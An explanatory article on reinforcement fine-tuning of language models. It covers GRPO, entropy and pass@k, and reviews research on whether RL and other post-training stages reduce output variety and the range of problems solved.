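# Reinforcement fine-tuning and the loss of rare solution strategies in language models

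## What are reinforcement fine-tuning, entropy and pass@k?

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a stage of language-model training in which the model generates responses to a set of prompts, a scorer grades them, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Earlier stages instead train the model to reproduce text from a fixed dataset. Developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to improve models at mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks. After RL, a model usually gets far more problems right on its first attempt.

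Along with this gain, the model often loses some of the solutions it could find before. It may never solve a problem that the earlier model solved once in a hundred attempts, however many times it tries. Where several methods lead to the right answer, it may use only one. Researchers disagree about how large this loss is and whether it is permanent, and much of the disagreement is due to differences in what they measure.

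### Responses as a probability distribution

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of next-token probabilities, as Lambert sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject:

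$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the response and *y_t* is the *t*-th token of the response. RL researchers call the model a policy, written π, when they treat it as a distribution over responses to a prompt.

Any exact wording has a tiny probability. A model that gives 0.99 probability to each token of a 500-token response will still produce that exact response less than 1% of the time. The useful quantity is the total probability of all responses that end in a correct answer, or of all correct responses that use a certain method.

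Temperature is a sampling setting that flattens or sharpens the next-token probabilities without changing the model. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, they become 0.75 and 0.25 at *T* = 2, and roughly 0.99 and 0.01 at *T* = 0.5. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. The same temperature applies to every token, so raising it makes both unusual but valid steps and arithmetic slips more likely.

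### One step of reinforcement learning

For example, the policy might generate eight complete responses, called rollouts, to a mathematics problem with a known answer. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If two rollouts are right, the group's average reward is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each reward leaves +0.75 for each right rollout and −0.25 for each wrong one. This difference is called the advantage, and it measures how much better a rollout did than the policy's average on the same problem.

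The optimiser then changes the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of the same textbook, gives the general shape of the update, which in the case of a whole rollout *y* with advantage *A* is

$$\Delta\theta \propto A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient term gives the direction to move the weights θ to make the rollout more likely. The advantage sets the size and sign of the move, so right rollouts become more likely and wrong ones less likely. Training repeats this over many prompts and steps.

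In this simple form, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, including tokens in any detour or mistake made on the way to a right answer. If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem in that step.

Using the group's own average as the yardstick is the central idea of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward, and that network is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO does without it. It also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

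$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

With two successes in eight, the advantage is about +1.73 for each success and −0.58 for each failure. A single success in eight gets about +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to problems that the policy almost always fails or almost always solves, and Lambert notes that some later variants drop the division for that reason. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping rule, which stops updating a token once its probability has moved a set distance in the intended direction from its value when the rollouts were sampled.

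Many recipes add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The reference model π_ref is usually a frozen copy of the model from before RL. Training maximises the expected reward minus β times this divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. The penalty limits overall drift but does not specifically protect rare solutions. Some recipes for mathematical reasoning omit it. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) did so to encourage exploration, and also discarded any group of rollouts that were all correct or all incorrect.

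### Human preferences and automatic checks

The reward can come from two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT made this the standard method in 2022. The scores vary by degree, so two correct answers can get different rewards because one is friendlier or better laid out.

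*Tulu 3* (2024) named the other kind reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that verifies the response. The function may check a final answer in mathematics or run unit tests, which are small programs that test whether code works as intended. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual setup, in which the reward is 1 if the answer is exactly right and 0 if not.

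A reward model can favour one correct solution over another, which could explain a loss of variety under RLHF. The pass-or-fail checker used in RLVR gives a correct algebraic proof and a correct geometric one the same reward, so if RLVR still drives out one of them, the checker's scores alone do not explain why.

### The place of RL in 2026 training pipelines

*RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes the standard order as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning, then RL. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces the base model, which only predicts how text continues. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example responses. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which uses higher-quality text and worked reasoning. According to Microsoft AI's (2026) report on its model MAI-Thinking-1, pretraining and mid-training provide broad knowledge and predictive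 skill but do not settle how the model should behave, carry out long tasks or use its computation while answering. The company uses RL to teach the model to reason and respond.

RL used to be a small addition at the end of training, but its share of compute has grown very quickly. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, compares RL with pretraining by GPU-hours, the number of processors multiplied by the hours they run. For DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, RL took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. The figure is more than 170% for Beam, an October 2026 model, and around 400% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, from November, although Lambert had to estimate the pretraining GPU-hours for Inkling. GPU-hours overstate RL's share of the arithmetic, because RL spends much of its time generating rollouts, which uses the hardware less fully. Lambert also cites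 an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and RL grow from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute at the start of 2024 to 55% at the end of 2026.

Two features of these pipelines complicate any comparison of a model before and after RL. First, mid-training already exposes the model to worked reasoning, so some of the "before" model's range may come from data chosen to prepare it for RL. Lambert doubts that a "true base model", with little ability to reason step by step, still exists. Second, several 2026 pipelines do not end with RL. Developers train a set of specialist models, each with its own RL run, and then train one final model to match the specialists' predictions on responses that the final model generates. Any narrowing in a specialist reaches users only if it carries over to the final model. Public experiments on narrowing mostly study a single RL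 run on an open model, which is simpler and much smaller than these pipelines.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. A 90–10 split has 0.47 bits, and an outcome that is certain has 0 bits.

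A model's entropy is hard to interpret without knowing which outcomes it covers. Researchers most often compute it over next tokens, averaged along a response, because the model outputs those probabilities directly. They can also compute it over final answers, or over solution modes, which are classes of correct responses that count as the same method under some stated rule. A model that always reaches the same answer by the same method, but words it differently each time, has high next-token entropy and zero entropy over answers and methods. Yue and colleagues write that a model's output entropy typically falls during RL, but this alone does not establish that the model has lost any way of solving a problem.

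Entropy is also a poor way to detect rare methods. If a model uses one method 99% of the time and a second method 1% of the time, its entropy over methods is only 0.08 bits, so losing the second method would barely change it. Yet 256 responses drawn from that model would have a 92% chance of including the second method at least once.

### Pass@k

To find out what a model can do with repeated attempts, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled responses to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. If each independent attempt at one problem succeeds with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and so

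$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Nobody knows *p* exactly. The obvious shortcut is to draw *n* samples, count the *c* correct ones and put *c*/*n* in place of *p*. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives a biased result, and used a different formula:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* responses picked from the *n* without replacement are all wrong. The formula needs *n* to be at least *k*, and its average over repeated experiments equals the true value. On hard problems, the shortcut can understate what a model with rare solutions can do. For example, suppose a problem has *p* = 0.01 and an evaluator draws 200 responses to estimate pass@100. The true value is 0.63, but the shortcut averages about 0.55.

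The model in that work was Codex, which OpenAI had trained to write code. One version solved 37.7% of 164 programming problems with a single sample each. With 100 samples per problem, it produced at least one working program for 77.5% of them, but identifying that program required the unit tests. When Chen and colleagues instead picked the sample to which the model gave the highest average token log-probability, the share fell to 44.5%. Pass@k therefore measures how often a model can solve a problem in k samples if a perfect checker picks the answer, and a user who wants one answer and has no checker will get a correct one much less often.

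Temperature also affects pass@k. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because with many attempts the benefit of more variety outweighs the extra errors. When two models are compared at the same temperature, that temperature may not be best for both.

In mathematics, a response can also reach the right number by luck despite bad reasoning, and more attempts make this more likely. Yue and colleagues therefore checked samples of the reasoning by hand. They also point out that even random tokens would eventually spell out a solution if *k* were astronomically large, so pass@k is a useful measure of a model only when *k* is small enough to run in practice.

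### How the curves can cross

A model can improve at pass@1 and get worse at pass@k for large *k*. In an invented example, the base model solves problem A with probability 0.1 and problem B with probability 0.01. After RL, it solves A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.

| Attempts per problem (*k*) | Base model, average pass@k | After RL, average pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.055 | 0.45 |
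| 10 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 17 | 0.495 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 0.508 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

On a single attempt, the model after RL scores about eight times higher than the base model. Its curve levels off at 0.5 within a few attempts, because by then it always solves A, and it never solves B. The base model's curve climbs slowly, overtakes at 18 attempts and reaches 0.96 at 256. Yue and colleagues measured similar crossings on real benchmarks.

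The example assumes that RL reduced the probability of solving problem B to exactly zero. If the probability were instead 1 in 10,000, the average at 256 attempts would be 0.51, and an evaluator would have about a 97% chance of seeing no solution to B. A test of that size can therefore show that a solution has become much rarer, but not whether RL has removed it entirely.

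## What do supervised and preference training do to the variety of outputs?

Models were losing variety before anyone trained them with RLVR, and training stages other than RL also reduce it. In one family of open models, supervised fine-tuning removed far more variety than the RL that followed. How much variety a stage removes depends heavily on its training data.

### Supervised fine-tuning compared with RLHF

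Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained LLaMA 7B to imitate human summaries of Reddit posts. They then applied RLHF, using a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the model before RLHF and 16 after.

They scored each set of 16 in three ways. The wording score counts distinct sequences of one to five words, corrected for length. The meaning score is the average distance between vectors from Sentence-BERT, a network that gives similar texts similar vectors. The contradiction score uses a model that classifies whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. RLHF produced better summaries than the supervised model, but their wording and meaning scores were much lower. The contradiction scores barely differed.

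The reward model's preferences do not seem to fully explain the reduced variety. Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model, without any RL. Across posts, these summaries varied at least as much in wording and meaning as the supervised model's unselected summaries, while RLHF summaries varied slightly less. A stronger KL penalty should hold the policy closer to the supervised model, but it lowered both performance and the variety of summaries for a given post.

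These variety results cover only summarisation. Early tests on instruction following showed no meaningful difference, perhaps because the scores are suited to short texts. Kirk and colleagues did not compare either model with the base model, so their experiment does not show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

### Variety at each stage of training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published the weights after every stage. They compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters each:

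- the base model
- three stages of the Think lineage, which writes out its reasoning before answering
- three stages of the Instruct lineage, which answers directly
- six RL-Zero models, which developers made by applying RL straight to the base model

Think and Instruct are both trained with supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then RLVR. Like RLHF, DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, but it does not use a separate reward model.

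The 15 tasks included three sets each for summarisation, coding and mathematics, two for instruction following, two of open-ended or contested questions, one for creative writing and one test of common misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt at temperature 0.6 and scored only the final answers, without any written reasoning. They used versions of the same three scores, plus the Vendi score, which converts the similarities in meaning into an effective number of different responses.

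The table shows how much the meaning score changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's score, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Variety left at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score measures the effective number of distinct responses in a set. Across 16 responses, it was about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 after either full training lineage.

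Almost all of Think's loss of variety came in supervised fine-tuning, on 2.3 million examples from only two teacher models. Instruct's supervised stage starts from the Think model after that fine-tuning, not from the base model. Variety had therefore already fallen to 38% of the base level, and training on examples from a wider range of sources raised it to 62%, so supervised fine-tuning can also add variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports that the effect depends on the model and dataset, and that fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's variety towards that of the training data.

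RL, as well as supervised fine-tuning, may have contributed to the Think result. The two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, had gone through RL, so the student may have copied outputs that RL had already made less varied.

The 93% for RL-Zero is also weaker evidence than it looks, because training that barely changes a model will barely change its variety too. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the six RL-Zero models got 50–61% right on one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the final Think model. Instruct's RL stage did raise GSM8K accuracy, from 77% to 80%, and it removed variety equal to 37% of the base level.

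### Variety of wording and variety of meaning

On creative writing, the final Think model's wording score rose from the base model's 0.23 to 0.80, while its meaning score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Its 16 stories were more similar in content, even though their phrasing was more varied. A judge model still preferred them to the base model's stories 97% of the time. Part of the rise in the wording score may reflect less repetition within each story, because the score also drops when a single story repeats itself, as base models' stories often do. On GSM8K, both scores fell.

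*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguished variety in next-token predictions from variety in finished outputs, and found that supervised and reward-based training affect the two differently.

The meaning score does not count distinct solution strategies, because two different proofs of one theorem can have similar vectors. Karouzos and colleagues also discarded the reasoning, where a Think model might have tried several methods before writing up the same answer.

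They also ran the Think models with reasoning switched off, to test whether reasoning before answering reduced variety. They concluded that it did not, and that the loss of variety lies in the model's weights. Their scores support this on most tasks but not on summarisation. For Reddit posts, switching off reasoning doubled the final model's score for variety in meaning from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got much worse, so some of the recovered variety probably comes from bad summaries.

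### How much of the loss is just fewer mistakes?

Wrong answers add to variety, so a model that stops making mistakes will look less varied even if it keeps every correct method. To separate this effect from a loss of correct methods, Karouzos and colleagues recomputed the meaning score using only correct responses, on six tasks with automatic checks. The last column below is the fall in the score among correct responses divided by the fall among all responses.

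| Task | All responses, base → final Instruct | Correct responses only | Share of the fall that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| Algebra (MATH) | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Coding (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
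| Coding (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

On five of the six tasks, most of the loss of variety remains after wrong answers are removed. On HumanEval, the drop in wrong answers explains nearly all of the loss. Karouzos and colleagues report that smaller shares of the loss remain, most notably 38% for MBPP, but not all of these shares follow from their published scores.

Both sets of figures are rough. The calculation needs at least two correct responses to a problem. The base model produces these for fewer problems than Instruct does, so the two averages may cover different problems.

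### Imitating one best move

Board games avoid the problem of RL-trained teachers because a program can work out the best moves. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) fine-tuned an already post-trained Qwen3-8B on ordinary tic-tac-toe and three variants. Some training sets showed one best move for each position, while others showed all the best moves for the same positions, using the same total number of examples.

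A player that improves has to give up some variety, since it must stop playing bad moves. Sha and colleagues calculated how much. Suppose a position has *n* legal moves, of which *k* are best, and the model plays a best move with probability *p*. Its entropy over moves is highest when it divides *p* equally among the best moves and 1 − *p* equally among the others:

$$H^{\max}(p) = h(p) + p \log_2 k + (1-p)\log_2 (n-k)$$

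Here *h*(*p*) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*. In a position with six legal moves, three of them equally best, a player that moves uniformly at random has an entropy of 2.58 bits. A perfect player has 1.58 bits if it chooses evenly among the three best moves and 0 bits if it always makes the same one, but it is equally strong either way.

The models trained on one best move per position fell well below this ceiling. Much of the drop came in the first few passes through the data, before accuracy had risen much. Models trained on all the best moves stayed closer to the ceiling at similar accuracy, although they were often less accurate when they answered without reasoning first. Sha and colleagues estimated entropy from eight samples per position, which tends to underestimate it and so exaggerates the distance to the ceiling. This bias does not explain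 why the two kinds of training data gave such different results.

Imitation can remove variety even without reward training, if each example shows only one of several equally good answers. Reasoning before the move also reduced entropy in 21 of 24 comparisons here, often with little gain in accuracy.

### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, a model acts as its own teacher. The student generates a rollout. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student, is given the same problem and a correct solution, and training moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) compared this with GRPO on four sets of science questions.

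| Starting model | Method | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distillation did better than GRPO with one attempt but worse with sixteen. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and a model that keeps changing its answer will eventually pick the right option by luck, so pass@16 may overstate GRPO's performance.

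A second experiment avoids this problem. Nicolicioiu and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs in which each valid route ran through a different category, such as birds or fruits. Over 64 rollouts per graph, the self-distilled model used fewer categories than the GRPO models. It also failed completely on a harder set of graphs that required having learned several kinds of route in training.

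Their explanation starts from how the teacher gets its example. If 90% of a model's correct rollouts use method A and 10% use method B, the example will usually show method A. A teacher that has just seen method A gives more probability to rollouts that resemble it, so method A gets the larger boost. Take two correct rollouts, *a* and *b*, and a teacher fixed at the starting model π₀. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy π* under this objective gives them the ratio

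$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{(s_a - s_b)/(1+\beta)}$$

Here *s_a* measures how much the correct examples support *a*. Seeing an example multiplies the probability of *a* by some factor, and *s_a* is the logarithm of that factor, averaged over the examples. The same definition gives *s_b* for *b*. Under the ideal solution to RL with a KL penalty, two correct rollouts with equal rewards keep their original 9-to-1 ratio, although actual RL runs can favour the common one. Self-distillation makes the ratio more lopsided whenever the examples support method A more than method B on average.

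Nicolicioiu and colleagues tried increasingly varied sets of outside examples, but the students' outputs stayed low in variety with every set. Measuring next-token entropy would not have revealed this problem, because on the science questions entropy was higher after self-distillation than after GRPO.

### Do human raters reward typical text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the preference data. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so a reward model that learns from their ratings will pay for typicality as well as quality. They write the reward as

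$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \epsilon(x)$$

The probability of a response under a base model, π_ref, is a proxy for how typical the response is. α is the strength of the bias, and ε is noise. α was estimated from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters still tended to rate the more probable response as more helpful, and α was 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model was used to calculate the probabilities.

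This is decent evidence that raters favour probable text, but not that they do so out of bias. Correctness is only one part of quality, so if clear or complete answers are also more probable, α partly reflects real quality.

With this reward, the ideal policy under a KL penalty of strength β is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

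If γ is 2, two equally good jokes whose probabilities start at a ratio of 9 to 1 end up at 81 to 1. The measured α does not directly give a value for γ, because *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, asking the model for several responses along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request. The result is only weak evidence for the theory, since such a prompt could work whatever had made the other responses rare. Stating the probabilities may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers. At 100 answers, the method's coverage on simple questions ranged from about 6 points worse to 6 points better.

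The stage-by-stage results limit how much typicality bias can explain. The largest loss of variety in Olmo 3 came in supervised fine-tuning, which uses no preference ratings. Instruct's 23-point loss under DPO fits the theory better, but much of Olmo 3's preference data came from comparisons between stronger and weaker models or from an AI judge, so a human preference for familiar text could have influenced that data only indirectly.

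Kirk and colleagues' experiment with the KL penalty is a more direct test of the theory. The theory predicts that a larger β should bring γ closer to 1 and preserve more variety, but they found less variety. However, the formula describes a fully optimised policy, which a real training run may never reach, and the experiment covered only one summarisation task. Typicality bias may well add to the loss of variety under RLHF, but nobody has yet shown how much by training on preference data with the bias removed.

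## Do RL-trained models solve fewer problems than their base models when both get many attempts?

Often they do. In most public measurements, the gap is a few percentage points and grows as training continues. But some RL-trained coding models solve more problems than their base models, even when both get a thousand attempts.

An early sign of the pattern appeared in *DeepSeekMath*, where RL raised an instruction-tuned model's majority-vote accuracy over K answers on two benchmarks but did not raise its pass@K. *DeepSeekMath* attributes this to RL making correct answers more common among those the model could already produce, without improving its underlying ability. Yue and colleagues then compared RL-trained models with their base models across several model families, tasks and algorithms, and much of the later debate is about their results.

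### The crossing curves

Yue and colleagues compared these models with their RL-trained versions:

| Task | Model before RL | RL-trained version | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | SimpleRLZoo, Oat-Zero, DAPO | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME24, AMC23 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Code-R1, DeepCoder | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
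| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | trained on Geometry3K | MathVista, MathVision |

The mathematics models had no fine-tuning before RL. The code and image runs started from models that were already fine-tuned, so their results are compared with those starting models rather than with base models.

Yue and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled responses at temperature 0.6. In mathematics, they drew 128 responses per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the two small ones, AIME24 and AMC23.

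They report that the RL-trained model solved more problems on every mathematics benchmark when both models got few attempts, but the base model overtook it within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the 32B base model's solve rate with 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher than that of its RL-trained version. On AIME24, a 30-problem competition, the RL-trained models Oat-Zero and DAPO initially led by up to almost 30 points but fell behind as the number of attempts grew. The results for code and for mathematics with images followed the same pattern.

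When the prompt has no worked examples, base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical responses. This lowers their scores a lot at *k* = 1 but very little at *k* = 128, where only one response has to be correct. So part of the RL-trained models' lead at small *k* probably comes from better formatting.

Another setting, top-p, may exaggerate the loss at large *k*. At each step, the software samples only from the smallest set of most likely tokens that together hold at least 95% of the probability. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A temperature of 0.6 changes these to about 0.975 and 0.025. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, the first token alone exceeds 95%, so the second will never appear, however many attempts the model gets. RL tends to make next-token probabilities more lopsided, so this cut-off probably removes more alternatives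 from the RL-trained model than from the base model. Without the cut-off, the RL-trained model could still produce some of the missing solutions.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains the crossing as polarisation, in which RL pushes the success rate towards 1 on some problems and lowers it on others. Yue and colleagues' breakdown of Minerva by problem fits this. After RL, Qwen2.5-7B had more problems with a success rate near 1, fewer with rates such as 0.1 or 0.2, and more with a rate of exactly 0.

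A smaller replication found a weaker effect. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) sampled 256 responses per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, before and after RLVR. Each model's before and after pass@k curves converged as *k* grew, and at large *k*, pass@k was the same or slightly lower after RLVR.

### Six algorithms and a longer run

The released models differ in data, algorithm and length of training, so Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms. All six are policy-gradient methods, and several differ mainly in how they calculate the advantage. The team trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, with 8 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. They tested the models on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500. They also trained the GRPO model for longer.

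| Model | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, new Omni-MATH problems | Pass@1, MATH500 | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@256, new Omni-MATH problems | Pass@256, MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 9.9 | 10.2 | 34.5 | 67.2 | 69.1 | 96.2 |
| PPO | 27.2 | 26.8 | 75.2 | 65.8 | 69.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 24.4 | 23.8 | 73.5 | 65.5 | 67.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.6 | 28.1 | 75.0 | 66.4 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
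| Reinforce++ | 28.2 | 28.0 | 75.4 | 67.7 | 69.7 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 31.4 | 26.5 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 67.0 | 96.4 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 26.1 | 25.1 | 74.4 | 66.3 | 68.3 | 97.2 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 33.6 | 27.1 | 75.4 | 65.3 | 66.6 | 96.0 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 42.5 | 28.3 | 76.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 | 95.4 |

In the six-algorithm comparison, the base model did not always win at large *k*. All six RL-trained models beat it at pass@256 on MATH500, and three of the six did on the new Omni-MATH problems, though by less than a point. Pass@1 had more than doubled in every case, with almost no loss of problem coverage.

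The longer run is better evidence of narrowing. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5, while pass@256 fell from 66.3 to 64.3. The loss was larger on problems the model had not trained on, where pass@256 ended 5.2 points below the base model, or about 43 of the 821 problems. The last 300 steps added only 3.2 points to pass@1 on those problems. This is one run of one algorithm, so it does not show whether the other five algorithms would have reduced pass@256 as much with more training.

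*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes always reporting the change in pass@256 from the base model alongside pass@1. On the new Omni-MATH problems, that change is −0.8 points for GRPO at 150 steps and −5.2 at 450, so the assessment of GRPO depends heavily on how long the model is trained.

Yue and colleagues also calculate a "sampling efficiency gap", the base model's pass@256 minus the RL-trained model's pass@1. On the new Omni-MATH problems, the gap ranges from 41 points for RLOO to 45 for ReMax, according to the table. They conclude that current algorithms are far from making full use of what the base model can do. The gap measures how much better the base model would do with 256 attempts and a perfect checker than the RL-trained model does with one attempt. It is a weaker measure of how far RL is from an upper limit, because 256 is an arbitrary number of attempts and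 the calculation assumes that RL cannot take a model past its base.

### Temperature, rollouts and the KL penalty

If RL only made the model's sampling less random, a higher temperature should restore the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its next-token entropy matched that of the base model at temperature 0.6. On AMC23 this took a temperature of 0.9, which raised the entropy from 0.22 to 0.47. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Lower entropy therefore explains only part of the loss. But matching the average entropy does not restore the original distribution, because a higher temperature also adds mistakes.

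They also increased the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32. A larger group is more likely to include a rare solution. For example, a solution with a probability of 1% turns up in 8% of groups of 8 and 28% of groups of 32. Pass@128 improved, but the base model still overtook the RL-trained one. The 32-rollout run was stopped after 220 steps, before it had converged, because of its cost. Coverage falls as training goes on, so some of the improvement may come from the shorter training.

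In Yue and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty to GRPO reduced coverage further. With a coefficient of 0.001, pass@1 was similar with and without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower with it. Kirk and colleagues' summarisation models also produced less varied outputs under a stronger penalty. Yue and colleagues tested only one coefficient, so a larger one might still protect coverage, but a small penalty does not reliably do so.

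### Were the solutions already in the base model?

Yue and colleagues also claim that RL-trained models use only reasoning that their base models could already produce, but their evidence for this is weaker than for the crossing curves.

A problem counts as solved here if the model solved it in at least one attempt. On AIME24, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the base model's 23. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20. The RL-trained model missed four problems that the starting model had solved, and solved one that the starting model had missed.

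Lists like these change somewhat between runs of the same model, so a difference of one or four problems is hard to interpret. If a model solves a problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, it has a 37% chance of not solving it in another 1,024 attempts. Telling whether RL adds solvable problems while removing others requires larger tests, which a later section discusses.

The second piece of evidence is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a response of *T* tokens,

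$$\text{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

A response has low perplexity under a model when the model gives its tokens high probability on average. For each of two AIME24 problems, Yue and colleagues sampled 16 responses from Qwen2.5-7B and 16 from its RL-trained version, then calculated the perplexity of both sets under the base model. The perplexities of the RL-trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so they looked like typical base-model text.

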